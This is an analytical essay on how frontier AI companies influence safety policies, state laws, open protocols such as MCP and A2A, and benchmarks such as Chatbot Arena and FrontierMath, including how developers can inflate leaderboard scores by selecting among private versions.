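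Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace. Williams and Freund, of the research centre GovAI, find this largely persuasive. They point out that the old commitment was weaker than many readers thought, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a rival passed the same threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic kept its existing protections and added public Risk Reports every three to six months. But it still largely assesses its own work, and Williams and Freund worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the extra reporting.

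The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The higher one covers new weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses it if it can stand in for one of the few hundred specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need. The policy no longer has a threshold for radiological and nuclear weapons, though SB 53 still covers them.

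OpenAI loosened its framework before the laws arrived. It had said it would not release a model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that under the April 2025 version, OpenAI would consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable safeguards, or a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI also moved persuasion out of the framework and said it would handle it through other policies (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*).

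The EU Code brought that subject back under the name of harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the Code and SB 53, covers it. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and sets no risk tiers for manipulation, so the Code has not yet produced much of a test for it. For biological weapons, the framework's middle tier repeats the April 2025 threshold almost word for word. The framework also adopts California's figures, but its definition of severe harm mentions more than 50 deaths and omits the serious injuries that count equally in the statute. The definition is not exhaustive, so the omission may just be loose drafting.

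Google DeepMind has made its framework stricter in some ways and looser in others. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a newsletter summary, identifies two main changes in the April 2026 version. The company now tracks some risks at an earlier stage, and it has raised its security standard for models that criminals could misuse. But the framework lets Google DeepMind accept lower security if that matches what other developers apply to similar models. The company may also consider what rival models can already do, and how few safeguards they have, when it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. Anthropic's first policy ruled out this comparison. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes rivals' models, but the law does not stop a company from considering them in its release decisions.

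Anthropic and OpenAI now also keep their legal compliance documents separate from their main safety policies. Anthropic says that its policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and that it deals with California's definition elsewhere. OpenAI names its governance document, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under California law. SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its "frontier AI framework", so a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy is probably harder to enforce, although the ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk still applies to it. A company can therefore use its voluntary policy to promise more than the law requires without risking a fine for breaking its framework.

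### How much the companies shaped the rules

*Coded for Privileged Access*, a 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl, is the fullest account of the drafting of the EU Code. It came out before the Code was final and draws on insider interviews and on lobbying papers that Google and Microsoft sent to EU member states.

Nearly 400 organisations took part in the drafting. Google complained to the Commission that model developers were "heavily outweighed". They were outnumbered, but they also had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups. Sources told the investigators that the other participants never received the minutes, despite a promise to share them. At the general meetings, most organisations had to submit questions in advance through an app, and officials normally considered the ten with the most votes. Civil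 society groups didn't get their own workshop until after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were possible.

Google and Microsoft argued, in identical wording, that large-scale illegal discrimination should move from the list of risks that developers must assess to a list of optional ones. The third draft of the Code made that change, and discrimination is not among the four compulsory risks in the final version. The third draft also softened the copyright rules, replacing a duty to check the rights to outside datasets with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to get information about them. The companies got what they asked for, but the drafters may have made the changes for their own reasons, such as concluding that discrimination belongs with the high-risk rules.

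The companies had leverage that other participants lacked, because a voluntary code is worth little if the main developers refuse to sign. One civil society representative said the drafters wanted to give companies "enough to get them to sign", but Meta still refused.

Companies' safety frameworks provided a model for California's SB 53, but a California Legislature analysis lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project. The law includes a finding that major developers had already made frameworks an "industry best practice" but that their reporting was not consistent or sufficient. It also requires developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", so future company practice may affect what the law means. Scholars call this legal endogeneity, the theory that firms' own practices come to define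 compliance.

Company opposition had mattered more a year earlier. SB 1047, a stricter bill, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, Anthropic asked for amendments, and Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He then convened a working group, and SB 53 puts its recommendations into practice. A California State Assembly committee analysis calls SB 53 "much narrower" and "very light-touch". Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI asked Newsom in August 2025 to treat companies that had signed the EU Code as complying with California's rules. SB 53 doesn't do that, although it does let the state accept equivalent federal rules for reporting incidents.

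New York's bill changed even more. The June 2025 text banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, publicly criticised it that month as too broad and said that multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations could endanger smaller companies. Hochul signed the bill only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result. The changes match what the companies wanted, but Hochul had other reasons to want them. Matching California's rules spares developers a second set of requirements, and President Trump had signed an order against state AI laws earlier in the month she signed the bill.

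Building on company texts did give lawmakers some evidence of how such policies work in practice, which they would otherwise have had to guess at. By the time SB 53 passed, Anthropic had been running its policy for two years and had published some of its own lapses. Anthropic (2026), a page that records the policy's history, lists a round of evaluations that finished three days late and tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company had also shown, in May 2025, that it could put the stronger safeguards into operation at reasonable cost.

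The company texts may also have limited what lawmakers asked for. California and New York both kept the duty to publish a framework but dropped the ban on dangerous releases. The leading companies already published frameworks, while the ban would have let the state overrule their judgement. This is the best evidence that the texts limited the laws, though lobbying and Newsom's veto of SB 1047 may have mattered more. Anthropic's own policy at the time included a promise to pause, so a law that copied it faithfully would have been tougher.

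On other points the rules went beyond what companies had volunteered by requiring incident reports to a state office, imposing fines for breaking a framework and, in Illinois, making audits compulsory. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that Europe's Code demands extensive measures against misuse, although the AI Act itself gives misuse little attention, but warns that so much company discretion could weaken the rules in practice.

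Anthropic has since asked for more than California or New York requires. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic proposed a federal testing regime, similar to the one for aircraft, that would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Under OpenAI's federal proposal, published eight days earlier, the evaluator cannot block a release.

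## Open protocols and the choice between sharing a standard and fighting over one

A company can set a standard without a committee or a legislature if it publishes something its rivals find worth adopting. Anthropic did this with its Model Context Protocol (MCP). The owner of a tool, such as a calendar or a customer database, writes a small program called an MCP server, which describes the tool to AI applications and carries out their requests. Connecting five AI assistants to twenty tools would take 100 separate pieces of software without a common format, but only 25 with one, because each assistant and each tool has to support the protocol just once.

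Anthropic let anyone use MCP for free. A year after the protocol's release, Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reported more than 10,000 active public servers and 97 million monthly downloads of the software kits for building with MCP. Download counts are a poor guide to the number of users because automated systems fetch the same kit many times. Adoption by OpenAI, Google and Microsoft is better evidence of success, because their products compete with Anthropic's Claude.

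### Why a company gives a protocol away

Anthropic earns its money from Claude, and Claude is worth more to a business when it can reach the business's own systems. If the protocol is open, other companies build those connections at their own expense. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) lists the motives that earlier research found among firms that support open-source software: cutting development costs, enlarging their market, and making a related product cheap while keeping an advantage elsewhere. All of these could apply to Anthropic. But the same connections also make ChatGPT more useful and make it easier for customers to replace Claude with it. Anthropic benefits overall only if the market grows enough to make up for this, or if a rival's protocol would otherwise have won.

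*Choosing How to Compete* (Besen and Farrell, 1994) analyses this kind of decision. Firms can make incompatible products and fight over whose technology becomes the standard, or they can share a standard and compete within it. Their choice depends on what each firm wants.

Two firms of similar strength may both prefer to fight over a standard, because the winner gets most of the market. Besen and Farrell call them Tweedledum and Tweedledee. Each tries to build an early lead, win over the makers of add-on products and announce its own products well in advance. The contest can use up much of the profit they are fighting for.

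In other markets, both firms want a single standard but each wants it to be its own. Game theorists call this the Battle of the Sexes, after a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, with firm A's first in each cell and firm B's second.

| Illustrative payoffs (A, B) | B uses A's protocol | B uses its own protocol |
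|---|---|---|
| A uses its own protocol | 6, 4 | 2, 2 |
| A uses B's protocol | 1, 1 | 4, 6 |

If B is sure that A will keep its own protocol, B gets 4 by adopting it and 2 by holding out, so B adopts it. If A is sure that B will keep its own, A adopts B's protocol for the same reason. Either protocol can become the standard, and once it has, neither firm gains by leaving. Each firm therefore tries to convince the other that it is committed, and thousands of finished connections are strong evidence of that. A firm can also make a concession. If A gives up some control and the payoffs in the top left cell become 5 and 5, A still does better than it would under B's protocol.

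In Besen and Farrell's remaining case, the Pesky Little Brother, a leader wants to keep its product incompatible, while a smaller rival wants to connect to it and reach the leader's customers. These numbers are also invented, and the leader's payoff comes first.

| Illustrative payoffs (leader, rival) | Rival builds a connection | Rival stays separate |
|---|---|---|
| Leader allows connections | 5, 5 | 8, 2 |
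| Leader blocks connections | 7, 1 | 7, 2 |

If the rival builds a connection, the leader blocks it, because blocking gets it 7 instead of 5. A rival that foresees this stays separate and gets 2 instead of 1. The leader then has no reason to spend money on blocking, and it gets 8. If the leader has no means of blocking, the rival connects and both get 5. In practice, a leader can block with patents or by changing its interface so often that the rival never catches up.

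MCP fits the Battle of the Sexes best. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were each large enough to promote their own protocol, but tool makers would then have had to support every one, so the three companies had more to gain from adopting MCP. IBM made a similar choice in August 2025, when it merged its Agent Communication Protocol into a rival protocol from Google.

Competitors can also combine their designs. In January 2026, the MCP project released MCP Apps, an extension that lets a tool show forms and charts inside a conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together from OpenAI's software kit for apps and a community project. Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, credits this collaboration to MCP's move to a neutral foundation, whose board he chairs. This probably overstates the foundation's role, because OpenAI had already added MCP to ChatGPT while Anthropic still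 owned the protocol.

The Pesky Little Brother case is a poor fit for MCP. MCP's Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone copy, change and sell the software, so Anthropic has no legal means of keeping a small rival out. Frequent changes could still put a small rival at a disadvantage, because a large company can more easily afford to rewrite its software. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes the July 2026 version as a break with earlier ones, but the changes had an ordinary engineering purpose, to let services run across many servers at once.

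Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share a standard for connecting their models to tools, but they still compete over the models themselves and keep the parameters of their best ones private.

### Who pays, who votes and who maintains the code

On 9 December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Linux and many other open-source projects. Anthropic had set up the Agentic AI Foundation with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Members' dues support the foundation, which publishes its price list. The dues below are for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation.

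| Tier | Dues | Say in the foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat on the Governing Board |
| Gold | $200,000 | Can nominate a candidate for a shared board seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on headcount | Can nominate people for committees |
| Associate (nonprofits, universities, governments) | None | No vote and no board seat |

The foundation has eight Platinum members, the most it allows, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Each Platinum member also has one representative on the Technical Committee, which reviews new projects. In January 2026, an engineer from Shopify took the Gold members' seat on the board. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) put the total membership at more than 250 in August, so the great majority of members have no board seat of their own.

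When the foundation opened, a participant on a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) mailing list said it looked like "a pay for access model". Cornejo replied that the W3C also charges fees, and that such fees mostly pay for administrative staff. Both have a point, but dues buy less influence than the price list suggests. The board controls the budget, recruits members and approves new projects, but it doesn't decide what goes into MCP. Model Context Protocol (2025) explained at the time of the transfer that each project keeps "full autonomy" over its technical direction.

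MCP's maintainers make those technical decisions. Anyone can propose a change, and a group of Core Maintainers meets every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals. Two of them are Lead Maintainers, who can veto any of the group's decisions and appoint or remove the other Core Maintainers. Model Context Protocol defines the lead role as "held for life", and if one lead leaves, the other picks the successor.

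Both leads, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work for Anthropic. So do at least two of the six other Core Maintainers, while Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI employ one each. Only the leads can propose a change to the governance rules, and approval requires a two-thirds vote of the Core Maintainers, or six of the eight. These four Anthropic employees could block a change but would need two more votes to pass one.

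The transfer limited Anthropic in one respect, because the Linux Foundation must now also approve any change to the governance rules. The other governance arrangements date from July 2025, when Anthropic still owned the protocol. Four months after the transfer, the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026) quoted Soria Parra as saying that "little has actually changed" in the project's governance.

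MCP is therefore formally open, with a free licence and a nonprofit host, but Anthropic's employees make the final decisions about its development. Part of this control comes from the official software kits, which are the reference implementation that other developers copy. If the written specification is unclear, most developers will do whatever the kits do. The Core Maintainers have administrative access to all of this code and also manage the roadmap, so they influence which problems the project takes up first.

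Maintainers of the Model Context Protocol hold their seats as individuals, not as representatives of their employers. According to the proposal behind the rules, one reason is to "prevent capture by any single organization". If Soria Parra took a job at Google, he would keep his veto and Anthropic would lose it. But the rules don't cap how many maintainers one company may employ, so a company can gain seats by hiring maintainers. Delimarsky worked at Microsoft before he joined Anthropic, and he became a lead in April 2026.

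The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, another Linux Foundation body, suggests a different remedy in *Governance Transitions*. When one company holds most of a project's maintainer seats, it recommends caps, elections or votes that balance organisations against one another. Anthropic's employees make up half of MCP's core group, just short of a majority, but they hold both vetoes. MCP's rules cite the programming language Python as a model for their hierarchy, but Python replaced its "benevolent dictator for life" with an elected council after its founder stepped down in 2018.

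There is a good case for leaving Anthropic's engineers in charge. They invented the protocol and do much of the work, and a small group with a final decision-maker can keep a design coherent when hundreds of people want additions. The leads must explain their reasoning in public, and under the rules they are supposed to step in only when the other maintainers can't settle something. The leads' veto power is not evidence that they have used it in Anthropic's favour.

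The licence provides another check. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft could copy the code and carry on under a new name if the leads started to favour Claude. That would be disruptive, because thousands of tool makers would have to choose between two versions, but the three companies could probably bring enough users with them to make the threat credible. A start-up has the same legal right but almost no chance of using it successfully.

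Lee and colleagues found a similar gap between what the licence allows and who controls the project in llama.cpp, an open-source program for running AI models on one's own computer. They examined 7,681 changes accepted between March 2023 and March 2026. The share from individual contributors fell from about 65% to 30% as chip makers, other companies and the core team contributed more. In February 2026 the founding team joined Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. Anyone can still download and alter the code, but the people who decide what goes into it now work for a company with its own interest in how the program develops.

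### Google's agent protocol

Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets AI agents from different companies give work to one another, which is a different problem from the one MCP solves. Each agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it. For example, Huawei's phone assistant can use A2A to ask an agent inside the messaging app WeChat to start a call.

Google launched A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation in June. Google said neutral governance would keep the protocol independent of any vendor and speed its adoption. In August 2026, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, where Google already had a board seat. Techzine's *Google transfers A2A to the Agentic AI Foundation* reports that Google compares its approach to Android. Android is an awkward model of neutrality because Google leads its development, even though its code is open.

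On paper, Google gave up much more control than Anthropic did. Under Agent2Agent's rules as of March 2026, a steering committee of eight companies makes the technical decisions. Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM each have one vote, and a simple majority can overrule Google.

However, reserving seats also has a drawback. Agentic AI Foundation's *Agent2Agent (A2A)* counts 1,289 contributors from 262 organisations, nearly all of which have no vote on the committee. An engineer from a small firm can in principle earn a vote on MCP, whereas A2A initially reserved its votes for large companies. The A2A committee was due to choose a permanent arrangement about 18 months after the project began, or around December 2026.

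### Choosing a friendly host

In *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006), the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole consider how the owner of a technology chooses a standards body. Users can't easily judge the technology, so the owner looks for a body that will examine and endorse it. Some bodies care more about the owner's profit and others more about users. Users learn little from the approval of a body that is very friendly to owners, because it endorses nearly everything. They trust a very strict body, but it may well refuse to endorse the technology. The owner therefore picks the friendliest body that users will still believe.

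Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a protocol's value to users could be anything from −6 to 4, with every value equally likely. The average is −1, so users won't adopt it on the owner's word alone. A strict body that endorses only protocols worth more than zero will approve this one 40% of the time. But users would also accept an endorsement from a body that approves anything above −4, because they would break even on average. This second body will approve the protocol 80% of the time, so the owner chooses that body.

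If the technology is less attractive, with a value between −8 and 2, users will trust only a body that rejects everything below −2, so the owner's chance of approval falls to 40%. Concessions also help. In the original example, a free licence worth 1 to every user would raise the average value to zero, and users would adopt the protocol without an endorsement.

An owner with an attractive technology can therefore choose a friendly host and concede little, while others must choose a stricter host or concede more. The two protocols roughly follow this pattern. MCP was already popular when Anthropic moved it, and it went to a host that left the maintainers' powers almost intact. Google gave A2A away after about two months, before users had much chance to judge it, and accepted one of eight votes. Two cases are weak evidence, and Google's rivals may have wanted equal votes because of its size,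 whatever they thought of the protocol.

Lerner and Tirole's account of endorsement fits less well. MCP joined the Agentic AI Foundation as a founding project, before there was a Technical Committee to review it, and developers could test whether it worked themselves. They had more reason to worry that Anthropic might later change the protocol to its own advantage. A host can ease that worry without judging the technology. Anthropic also helped to create its host, an option the owner in Lerner and Tirole's model doesn't have.

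### The Appia Foundation

AI safety standards are harder for users to judge than protocols. If a protocol is bad, connections fail and developers notice, but a weak safety test can go unnoticed until someone is harmed. On 17 June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced the Appia Foundation, which will write open specifications for assessing AI systems. Its 13 initial members include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, as well as industrial companies such as Siemens and Ericsson, but not Anthropic.

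Appia plans to turn broad international standards, such as ISO's, into criteria that an assessor can check. One layer of its specifications will cover requirements and guidance, and another will cover assessment. If OpenAI showed that a model met the relevant criteria, a bank building a loan-approval tool on that model could reuse OpenAI's evidence, and an assessor would examine only the bank's part. This could avoid a lot of duplicated work, especially for businesses that can't inspect the models they buy. But if the criteria for the model are too easy, every product built on it inherits the weakness.

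OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the goal as translating lessons from frontier development into practices that governments, companies and assessors can use. Because those lessons will come largely from companies like OpenAI, it has a chance to turn its own practices into the common ones. OpenAI now also takes part in SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee on AI, so it is no longer as absent from formal standards work as Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described. National delegations vote on that committee's texts, whereas Appia's initial members are all companies, including some, such as Nemko, that sell AI assessment or compliance services.

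Lerner and Tirole's model fits Appia better than MCP, because Appia's members need a body whose criteria outsiders will trust. In the model, though, the users who decide whether to trust an endorsement also bear the consequences. A bank might accept a fairly lenient specification because it keeps costs down, while the people it refuses loans to have no say. Appia's executive director, Craig Shank, says such people deserve systems "assessed against criteria that hold up to scrutiny", but no consumer group or union is among the initial members.

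Appia's specifications will not by themselves create a presumption of conformity with the EU's AI Act, because they are neither harmonised standards nor common specifications adopted by the European Commission. They are more likely to matter first in contracts and insurance. Armilla AI, which insures against AI risks, says it joined so that underwriters could price those risks using common evidence. An insurer loses money when a product it covers passes an easy test and then causes harm, so Armilla may have the strongest commercial reason of any initial member to want demanding criteria.

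## Benchmarks and leaderboards

A benchmark ranks companies against one another, whereas a shared protocol can benefit every company that adopts it. A high rank helps sell a model, and a developer can raise its score without improving the model in general. It can test many private versions and publish only the best, or collect more of the test data than its rivals. It can also fund or own the benchmark, and choose which results and settings to report. None of this requires copying the answers, and some of it is ordinary product development.

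### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also common in sport. This method gives each AI model *i* a strength π*ᵢ*, and its chance of beating model *j* is π*ᵢ*/(π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*). Beating a strong opponent therefore counts for more than beating a weak one, and Arena can compare two models that have never been paired, as long as they have opponents in common. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite the rankings when they launch models, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026).

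*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) covers 243 models from 42 providers and uses records of about two million contests from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on Arena. They started the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than rival closed models. From January to March 2025 they also collected a random sample of contests, which let them count the unreleased models that companies were testing under anonymous labels.

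Meta had 27 such models on the main leaderboard in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard and Reka, a start-up, had one. No academic laboratory had any. The companies did not have to publish the scores of versions they dropped. Singh and colleagues could not see those scores, so they could not measure how much Meta gained.

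Meta also chose which version of its Llama 4 Maverick model was ranked publicly. The model reached second place, but users were puzzled to find it worse than lower-ranked models. The likely reason, according to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, is that the version Meta entered was tuned for conversation and differed slightly from the one users could get.

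A company that runs its own model also gets data from each contest, since it sees every question sent to the model. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. Meta and Anthropic together received about 23%, bringing the total for the four companies to 62.8%. The 83 open-weight models, including Meta's, shared 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%.

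Part of the difference in data came from how often Arena showed each model. On their busiest days, single models from OpenAI and Google took part in up to 34% of contests, while Reka's maximum was 3.3%. Private versions also brought in data. When Cohere went from one version to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Developers whose models ran on someone else's servers could often request only 20% of the data from their own contests.

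To test how much Arena data helps a model, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model identically except for the share of Arena data in the training material, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions taken from Arena, the copies beat a Llama model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, as judged by an OpenAI model. They scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, so the Arena data improved performance on Arena's kind of question but not on general knowledge.

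In a point-by-point response to the study, Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human voters, so the gain there does not carry over to the live leaderboard. The objection is partly right. ArenaHard's rankings of different models closely match Arena's, but a model trained on Arena data might not gain as much with human voters. It would probably gain something, because 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January.

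Arena also denied favouring anyone. It said that any provider could test as many versions as its systems could handle, that large companies submit more because they build more, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But in the same reply it promised to state explicitly that providers may test several versions, which suggests that a small laboratory reading the old policy might not have known this. The two sides differ less on data shares than their statements suggest, since Arena put open models at 40.9% and the published study's two open categories add up to 38.6%.

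### How much selection is worth

Suppose a company tests several equally good versions of a model and publishes the highest score. The scores will still differ, because different voters judge each version on different questions. Assume that the scores are independent and normally distributed around the true level, with standard deviation *s*.

The best of ten scores stays below a given level only if all ten do. A single score has a 93.3% chance of falling below the true level plus 1.5*s*, so the chance for all ten is 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%. Half the time, then, the published score is more than 1.5*s* too high. The average excess is slightly larger, 1.54*s*, because the best score is sometimes far too high. For *n* versions the average is

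*s* × ∫ *n x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*x*,

with the integral taken over all values of *x*, where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. With *s* = 10 rating points, this gives:

| Versions tested | Average excess of the best score | In points, if *s* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56*s* | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54*s* | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00*s* | 20 |
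| 50 | 2.25*s* | 22 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten versions. A 20-point lead on Arena's scale means winning about 53% of contests. A customer would hardly notice that difference, but it can move a model up several places on a crowded leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues tested this by entering the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different labels. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four competing models scored between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points. Arena replied that the margins overlap, so the difference is statistical noise. That is true, but a company exploits that noise when it publishes the best of several scores. If the margins are the usual 95% intervals, they imply an *s* of about 10.

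That figure also suggests that Arena's estimate of the gain from luck alone is closer than that of Singh and colleagues. Their simulations showed a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions and about 50 points from 20. By the arithmetic above, the first would need an *s* of 65 and the second an *s* of 27, so the two results can't describe the same situation. Both values are also well above what the test with identical copies implies. Arena objected that the spread in the simulation was arbitrary, and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which corresponds to an *s* of about 5.

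Real versions of a model differ in quality, though. The Cohere researchers entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. Some of that gap may reflect a real preference among voters. Arena regards finding the version that people like best as a service to everyone, and it may well be useful to a company choosing a chatbot's style. But the result misleads readers who take it as a measure of general ability.

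The independence assumption probably makes the table's figures a little high. If the same unusual run of voters rates all the versions, their errors will be correlated, and picking the highest score will gain less. With a correlation of ρ between any two errors, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 would cut the 20 points to 14. The normality assumption matters more as the number of versions grows, because the result then depends on rarer scores.

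Votes cast after release gradually remove the part of a version's score that came from lucky early votes. Suppose a version's score is 20 points too high because it was selected on its first 2,000 votes. The new votes do not have this bias, so the combined score is about 10 points too high after another 2,000 votes and about 2 points too high after 18,000 new votes. New votes do not remove an advantage that comes from training on Arena's questions, because the new voters ask similar questions.

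### Arena's rules and customers

Arena has since changed its rules in this direction. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, lets every provider test several versions before release, subject to capacity. If a company releases a model that it tested anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until it has enough new votes, though it doesn't specify how many. A company that wants a ranking before the public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, which would rule out a repeat of the Maverick episode. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing, while Arena listed only 47 as retired.

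Arena did not adopt the main recommendation, which was to publish every score and not let anyone withdraw one. It still reports private results only to the provider, and it gives companies conversation data from their unreleased models to help improve those models. A company that tests more versions therefore still gets more data.

The companies at the top of the leaderboard are now also Arena's customers. In September 2025 Arena began selling evaluations to developers and other businesses. LMArena (2026), as the company was then called, named OpenAI, Google and xAI among those it worked with. *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* (Roof and Drew) also lists Microsoft. Sales were running at $30 million a year in December 2025. Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, wrote in a letter, *$100M in eight months*, that they had passed $100 million by June 2026.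 In October investors put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion (HedgeCo.Net, *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

Nobody has shown that a paying customer got a better rank. Arena also has a strong reason to keep its rankings credible, since few customers would pay for its evaluations if they stopped trusting the leaderboard. But customers pay for what they use, so a large customer that disliked a rule change could quickly spend less.

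### FrontierMath

OpenAI commissioned most of FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Epoch AI, a research institute, announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned. OpenAI could see the questions and the solutions, except the solutions to a planned set of 50.

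Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI required it to get permission before disclosing OpenAI's involvement in FrontierMath. Epoch AI asked for permission before the benchmark's November launch and got it shortly before OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December, with a FrontierMath score of about 25%. Epoch AI then named OpenAI as a funder, but it waited until January 2025, after contributors and outside researchers had raised concerns, to explain who owned the problems and who could see them. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI conceded that the contract had not barred it from telling them that an AI company was funding the work.

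OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal, according to a comment by Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI in the discussion of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Such a promise also leaves other uses open. As with Arena, a company that holds the answers can test ten versions of a model and keep the best, even without training on the problems. Nat McAleese, then at OpenAI, said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 at all. At the time, Epoch AI could not check the score independently because the set of 50 was unfinished.

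OpenAI's choice of settings made the 25% harder to interpret. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports a comment by Epoch AI's Elliot Glazer that OpenAI had let its models reason for far longer than users could. Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. It used a different selection of problems and probably less computing power, and OpenAI had changed the model since December, so the lower score is not evidence that OpenAI's claim was false. Customers who expected the advertised performance would still have been disappointed.

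Later results give some reassurance about OpenAI's access to FrontierMath problems. The benchmark's hardest section, Tier 4, had 48 problems, and OpenAI could see 28 of them with their solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, solved eight of the 48 at least once over two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen (25%) and three of the 28 that it could see (11%). The numbers are small, but a model trained on those 28 problems should have done better on them than on the rest.

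Epoch AI has since promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose sponsorship publicly without waiting to be asked. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* describes a later set of unsolved problems, for which the organization sells access to the programs that check solutions. It commits to offering these programs on uniform terms and never exclusively. OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the main benchmark under the original arrangement.

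Exclusive access also matters because answer keys can be wrong. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems in June 2026 because of errors. A developer that can see the answers can check whether its model's apparent mistake is an error in the key, while its rivals only get a lower score.

OpenAI's funding helped produce a useful benchmark, FrontierMath, which might otherwise have been much smaller or might not have existed. Epoch AI had approached several other possible funders first, and it could publish results for any company's model.

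### Tests that developers build

Companies have practical reasons to pay for benchmarks, because public ones become less useful for comparing the best models over time. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) expresses a question's power to tell the best models apart as *f*(θ − *c*) × (1 − *z*), where θ is the question's difficulty, *c* is the ability of the best models, and *z*, between 0 and 1, measures how far models or their developers already know the question. The function *f* is highest when difficulty matches ability. As models improve, the easy questions stop separating them, and only the hardest still do. AI systems overtook the human score on SuperGLUE, a language test, within 18 months of its release.

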